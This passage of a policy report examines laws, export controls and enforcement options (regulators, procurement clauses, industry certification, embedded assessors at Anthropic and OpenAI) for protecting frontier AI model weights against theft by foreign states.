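White House orders direct federal agencies, not private companies, but they can affect companies indirectly when an agency already has legal power over them, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports. The security partnerships under NSPM-11 and the September accord with technology executives are voluntary. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses how another White House order on AI could change security standards and funding for essential services.

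### Foreign parts, foreign investors and exported chips

American law is stricter about foreign ownership than about how well operators secure their servers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review foreign stakes in data centers and require security measures as a condition of approval. WilmerHale notes that CFIUS may also review real estate deals near listed military sites or in certain ports, and that a link to an undersea cable landing point can make an investment reviewable. But CFIUS usually has no deal to review when an American company builds a data center with its own money.

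The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data or to government-related data. Some vendor, employment and investment agreements may go ahead only if the company follows CISA's security requirements. This is one of the few binding American rules that target foreign adversaries and require specific security controls, but it does not protect model weights.

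Restrictions on parts mainly affect government purchases. Since 2020, section 889 of an earlier defense act has barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain equipment from five Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE. From December 2027, another law will bar agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese chipmakers. For private data centers, the Commerce Department has broad authority over technology from countries of concern, but PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported in June that the department had not finalized any rule specific to data centers. WilmerHale advises developers to trace where power, cooling and control equipment comes from and who writes and updates its firmware. The advice is sound, but much of it goes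 beyond what the law requires of private buyers.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have let approved operators ship large numbers of advanced chips abroad if they met security conditions based on FedRAMP's High baseline. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. When the Commerce Department made some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China possible in January 2026, it required buyers to have sufficient security procedures. This condition was mainly meant to keep the chips from military users, so a buyer could satisfy it without protecting any model from theft.

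Exporters must also watch for customers who might pass chips on. According to PYMNTS, a signed promise from the customer may not be enough if other circumstances look suspicious. Bills before Congress would raise the penalties and extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. They would also widen the government's power over remote access, so that renting an accelerator to someone abroad could count as an export. These rules and bills might lead operators to learn more about their customers, which would also help them notice a tenant attacking the facility from inside.

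### Proposals in Congress and at CISA

Three larger proposals would regulate the most advanced AI directly, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would add |
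|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Revised bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Bill | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to others from a model's unintended actions |

Approval before release comes late to prevent theft, because the finished weights and many checkpoints already exist by then. Evaluators inside a company could check security during training if their mandate covered it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, most of the new duties would not apply to developers until mid-2028.

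*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to put CISA in charge of protecting AI and add it to the 16 sectors that the government now recognizes as critical infrastructure. The plan would offer help before imposing duties. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote it, argue that one attack on a widely used model could harm several other sectors.

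The designation would give companies access to incident response, security software and current threat intelligence, often for free. The intelligence may be the most useful, because companies rarely see how states attack their competitors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the government will probably cover the leading models one day, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. The designation would not by itself require a developer to strengthen its defenses or vet its staff.

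Data centers may already have part of this status. New America reads NSM-22, a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, as designating them a critical part of American infrastructure. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025.

### Britain and China

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them government support in emergencies but no new security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add such duties for data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Unlike NIS2, it would therefore cover a large developer's own training hall. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and ministers could give them specific orders on national security grounds. Most of these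 duties depend on further regulations.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires data centers to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats, according to New America. Operators must follow a scheme that assigns systems to one of five protection levels based on how much harm a failure would do. Under the scheme's main technical standard, GB/T 22239-2019, level 4 systems should be able to withstand attacks from hostile, well-resourced, state-level organizations. Most commercial systems are at lower levels, so a Chinese AI company does not automatically face this requirement.

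China also restricts imported chips. Operators of critical infrastructure must submit purchases for review if they could affect national security, and in 2023 regulators told these operators to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. In 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Replacing foreign chips removes one possible route for American intelligence, but it does not show that the domestic chips are secure.

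### Whether any law demands protection against the strongest states

The table compares the main rules. Several are in force, but few mention a foreign state as the attacker.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | Attackers mentioned | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | None; the voluntary code lists insiders and non-state outsiders, plus others the company expects | Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million |
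| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Partly in force; main duties from December 2027 | Mainly manufacturers of digital products | None | National authorities; 2.5% of turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Large developers of frontier models | Internal or external parties | Attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
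| US Data Security Program | In force | US companies and people handling covered data | Six countries and people or companies tied to them | Justice Department; up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |
| Section 1513 | Directs the Defense Department to write a framework | AI contractors, once procurement rules require it | Insiders and adversaries who tamper or steal | Defense Department, through contracts |
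| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Most duties need further regulations | Larger data centers | None | Ofcom, for data centers; generally £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | In force | Network operators | State-level organizations, at level 4 of its scheme | Police and internet regulators; 10 million yuan |

No rule in force in the United States, the EU or Britain requires a commercial developer to protect its weights against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. China's level 4 comes closest in its wording but, unlike RAND's scale, does not distinguish such an operation from a state's routine hacking. American rules for classified systems are based on the assumption that attackers include foreign intelligence services. These rules would cover a model that the government ran on a secret network, but not the developer's other copies of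 the same weights.

A developer in California could therefore lose its best model to a foreign state without breaking SB 53, provided it had published its security practices honestly and followed them. In Europe, whether the developer had broken the law would depend on what "adequate" means for a model that foreign states want to steal. The Commission could settle that without new legislation by telling companies that their Security Goals must cover attacks by states, but it would still need a specification to check whether companies had met those goals.

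## Who should enforce the specifications and how

A specification does little if nobody checks whether companies follow it, or if nothing happens to those that don't. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined how American authorities and industry groups enforce security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then sketched four models for AI developers:

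- a regulator with powers from Congress
- security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government
- certification by an industry body
- self-regulation with government help

Mitch and colleagues rated each enforcement model on the security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how well it would limit costs to the industry. The ratings are judgments based on case studies, published work and 17 interviews in early 2025. Relatively few of the interviews were with people then working at AI companies. They found too little public data on the security of regulated companies to determine which kind of regime protects best.

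### Reactors, chemical plants and hospitals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has strong leverage over power companies because nobody may run a reactor without its license. Operators must report performance figures and any event that could compromise security, and the commission focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It can change, suspend or revoke a license, and it publishes its enforcement actions.

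The NRC also stages mock attacks on the plants. In the 1990s, these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. In 2005, Congress required an exercise at every plant at least once every three years. By then the industry had hired Wackenhut, a security firm that guarded nearly half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. The same law also told the commission to limit conflicts of interest in the exercises.

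The rules for chemical plants were more flexible. They applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, that each site could meet in its own way. A university, for example, could control access to one laboratory building instead of fencing a whole campus. Government inspectors reviewed each site's security plan and helped improve it. But an outside review in 2020 found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the program in more than a decade. The program's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA could no longer enforce the rules. A data center can outlast a temporary law, so Congress should not give an AI security law an expiration date.

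Health care shows that a regulator with too few people struggles to enforce its rules. The federal privacy rules for medical records cover more than a million organizations. The office that enforces them lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, or about one for every 17,000 organizations. In the early years it relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked some of them and found weak protection of sensitive information and no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

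An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. With 60 inspectors, it could assign five to each of a dozen developers. It would probably struggle more to hire people who understand both AI clusters and foreign intelligence services, because the developers want the same people and can pay them more.

### A regulator with powers from Congress

IAPS and Nevo expect developers to spend too little on security if left to themselves, but a law can bind them. Mitch and colleagues propose turning NIST's AI center into a regulator within the Commerce Department, with a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

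Developers would register their models, which the regulator would sort into three tiers by the computation used in training. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to write a detailed security plan and accept regular inspections. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the plan with what people do. Teams from the NSA or CISA would try to break in. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and employees could report violations in confidence.

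A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, for example 30 days to fix a critical weakness or 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it. In the study's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days. The regulator could also halt training or release of a model, which a developer in a close race would probably fear more than the fine.

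Mitch and colleagues rate this model highest for security and compliance, and worst for burden on industry. The security rating seems a little generous, because they credit the model with defending against states, yet its strictest requirements aim at roughly SL3 and SL4, which would not protect against states' top-priority operations.

The tiers could also become outdated. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years. A new model of equal ability would then fall into the middle tier, where developers face only baseline controls and yearly audits. The board could lower the threshold, but the regulator would do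 better to consider a model's tested abilities as well.

### Security as a condition of federal business

The government could start sooner, without a new law, by using its power as a customer. It would need only a memorandum from the White House budget office and a new clause in the procurement rules. FedRAMP would get an AI branch, and a developer that wanted federal business would hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. Approval might last two years, with regular scans and audits during that time. If a developer failed to fix a problem, the government could suspend or withdraw the approval and warn other agencies that use its models.

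Mitch and colleagues rate this model medium on all three measures. Its main weakness is that a developer can avoid it by declining federal work. FedRAMP has also had trouble keeping up with applications from cloud companies, and some agencies have used unapproved services rather than wait.

A less obvious problem is that the required security level depends on the harm a compromised model could do to the agency, not on how much a foreign state would gain by stealing it. In the study's example, a model that handles personnel records would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, while one that handles secret intelligence would need SL5, which is stricter than anything the proposed regulator would demand. A developer could therefore sell its most capable model for personnel work and protect it only at SL3.

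Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, even though the developers don't have to apply the full set of controls to the systems where they build those models. A procurement clause should therefore cover every copy of the weights, wherever the developer keeps it.

### Certification by an industry body

Engineers who run AI clusters are well placed to know which controls work and what they cost. They can update the requirements faster than a government agency, and companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. Under this approach, developers would form a consortium whose committees would write the requirements, accredit auditors, decide on certification and settle disputes. Government representatives could attend but not vote. A public register would list certified models. A developer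 that failed to fix its problems would lose its certificate, and the consortium would publish the reasons.

Mitch and colleagues expect medium-low security and compliance because the consortium would have to keep its requirements mild enough to attract members. They rate the burden as low in their main comparison but moderate elsewhere in the study.

The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some utilities did not follow them. The industry's own standards body therefore asked Congress for legal power, which it received in 2005. The payment card industry has had more success without a regulator, largely because merchants need to accept cards and the card companies can set conditions in their contracts. But researchers found that some of the scanning tools used for certification missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses could still get a certificate.

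An AI consortium would have no comparable hold over its members. It could gain one if insurers, cloud companies or large customers refused to deal with uncertified developers.

### Self-regulation with government help

Leading developers have money, skilled staff and good reasons to protect their most valuable property. Government help could also start right away, while a regulator would take years to establish. The NSA and CISA could test companies' defenses, and the government could help vet staff and write missing standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's security measures with existing standards and found that several, including regularly trying to steal one's own model weights, had no detailed standard.

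Agencies could also warn companies about attacks. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that hackers are sending fake login pages to AI researchers. It would write a declassified summary, and one lead agency would pass it to the companies. The companies would search their systems and report the results, even if they found nothing. The lead agency would then remove the companies' names and send the results to the intelligence agencies. At present, government warnings are sometimes of little practical use and companies have to deal with too many agencies, according to people Mitch and colleagues interviewed.

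Under this model, nobody would inspect the companies, and the only penalty for weak security would be lost business and reputation. The study rates both security and compliance as low.

| Model | Who inspects | What happens on failure | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Government inspectors and attack teams | Deadlines, fines, a halt to training or release | High | High | High |
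| Condition of federal use | Accredited assessors | Loss of approval for federal work | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Accredited auditors | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with help | Nobody, unless the company asks | Market pressure only | Low | Low | Low |

### What companies have promised on their own

Self-regulation would be more convincing if developers had already made firm promises. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the most serious risks of their models, including theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at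 8 percent.

Many of the promises are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Several measure their risk relative to their competitors' risk, so they could all lower their standards together. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could at least warn the board when managers ignore the framework.

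The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they are weak evidence of how well any one company defends against theft. They also rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the low scores reflect choices as well as inexperience.

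Mitch and colleagues found similar variety in security. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of at least six standards and guides, and differed in which model capabilities would trigger stronger protection. Without a shared specification, customers can't easily compare the three frameworks.

This evidence and the record in health care and defense contracting favor outside enforcement. Government could begin with a procurement clause, which needs no new law, and train assessors while Congress debates whether to create a regulator. A regulator could later apply the same specification to developers that have no federal contracts. If Congress never acts, the clause would still cover some of the most important companies.

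### Five ways to check a company

Whoever enforces a specification needs evidence that a company meets it. Each common method can miss something that another would find.

| Method | What it can show | How a weak site could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Document audit | That the company has rules and keeps records | Staff ignore the rules |
| Inspection | That walls, locks, guards and procedures match the plan | Staff prepare for the visit |
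| Attestation and automated scans | Which firmware and software a machine reports, and known flaws | A forged report, or a flaw that the scanner does not know |
| Penetration test | That a skilled team can, or did not, get in | The company limits what the team may try |
| Resident assessors | How people work from day to day | The company keeps them away from sensitive systems |

"Attestation" can mean a signed report from a chip, and regulators also use the word for a signed statement in which managers vouch for their own company, the method that worked badly in health care and defense. A chip's report is harder to fake, but TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can fake one.

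The methods also differ in how often an assessor can use them. A scanner can check thousands of machines every day, whereas a serious break-in attempt takes scarce specialists weeks. The NRC uses routine reports to help decide where inspectors go, and this approach would suit AI data centers too. If the daily reports showed machines with unapproved firmware, inspectors could start with the hall that houses those machines.

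### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two developers let outside assessors work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

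OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, a safety lab, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

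These assessors mainly check whether the models behave as intended, not whether a spy could steal them. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment (whether a model pursues its developers' aims) and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a wider role in which assessors would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Those commitments could include weight security. But so far METR has used its access to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

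The arrangement could still suit security. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. The risk of theft also depends on these. A resident could notice that staff prop open a door, share a password or approve each other's requests without reading them, none of which would appear in a document.

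METR's first reports give some idea of how independent such assessors can be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A consultant paid by the company might have left that out. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Security reports would probably include even less evidence, because a list of weaknesses helps attackers.

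Critics doubt that the companies have given up any real power. Amodei compared the assessors to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and notes that METR itself says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. OpenAI gives its assessors even less access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of that promise. The program's terms bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the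 information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and a power company can't dismiss the resident inspectors whom the NRC stations at its reactors. An AI specification could give inspectors similar protection by having the regulator choose them, pay them and move them to another company after a few years, before they become too friendly with the staff they inspect.

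Resident assessors also increase the number of insiders, and their organizations can be easier to attack than the developer. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March. It also reported that attackers had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. A specification should require assessors to pass the same vetting as the developer's staff and to keep their working files on the developer's premises.

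### Whether audits reward paperwork

A common complaint about audits is that companies learn to satisfy the auditor rather than stop attackers. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organizations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing it makes them secure. This problem is worse when the company chooses and pays its assessor, as it would under the federal authorization model, because an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business. The government could instead assign assessors at random from an approved list.

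The usual answer is to test security by attacking it, because if a test team gets dummy weights out of a building, security has failed, however good the company's records are. NSA and CISA teams already test some companies for free, and Nevo's proposal for quarterly attacks would make such tests central to enforcement.

Test attacks can also become a formality. A company may bar testers from its most important cluster or tell its guards the date. If it could lose a contract by failing, it would have a strong reason to argue for an easy test. The regulator should choose the targets, keep the timing from most of the staff, and penalize companies for failing to fix weaknesses rather than for having them. Most of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied already allow time to fix problems before imposing a penalty.

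A break-in test can't show whether the company vetted a technician properly or where its electrical transformers came from, so auditors still need documents for these. Document reviews and break-in tests work best together. For example, if a security plan states that hardware limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, testers could check this by trying to send a large file out through the management network. An afternoon of testing would give the regulator better evidence about the limit than another signature on the plan.

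Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that for resident assessors, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. For security, repeating the test after each repair would show whether the company had fixed the cause or only blocked the route the first team used.

### Facilities in other countries

An American regulator needs the host government's consent to inspect a data center abroad, but it can forbid American developers to send model weights to any site that has not passed an inspection. A host government that wants the investment would then have a reason to let the inspectors in. The EU's AI Act instead makes access to the EU market conditional on compliance.

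Export licenses are another way to enforce specifications at foreign sites. The seller's government can require a buyer to meet a specification before the accelerators leave the country, as the withdrawn American export rule of January 2025 would have done. The government has less influence after delivery. It can refuse the next order or stop the supply of spare parts, but it can hardly take back chips that are already running. A license should therefore give inspectors a right to return for as long as the buyer uses the chips, and should state what happens if the buyer resells them.

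Private certification is easier to apply across borders than government regulation. A shop in Brazil that accepts cards faces the same card security standard as one in Ohio because the requirement comes through contracts. An AI developer could likewise require every data center it rents to hold the same certificate. This would help most against criminals, since a private auditor abroad may be unable to resist pressure from the local intelligence service.

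Attack tests are the hardest part of enforcement to carry out abroad. Few governments would invite the NSA to break into a data center in their country, because the testers might later exploit what they learned. Countries could instead accept one another's assessments. About 30 already do so for security products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but generally only at the lower levels of assurance. For sites that have to withstand attacks by states, joint teams from close allies are more realistic.

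Under a treaty limiting AI development, international inspectors would need to confirm that a data center was doing only permitted work. Some inspectors might come from a rival country, so the site would have to convince them without revealing its weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal addresses part of this problem by closing hidden channels through which data could leave. A slow, one-way link could serve both security and verification, since it keeps weights in and is simple enough for both sides to examine.

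Such a treaty would probably not replace national enforcement, judging by nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but each country remains responsible for protecting its material from theft, and the agency reviews that protection only when invited. Governments are unlikely to give an international body more access to their most valuable AI data centers than they give the agency to their uranium stores.
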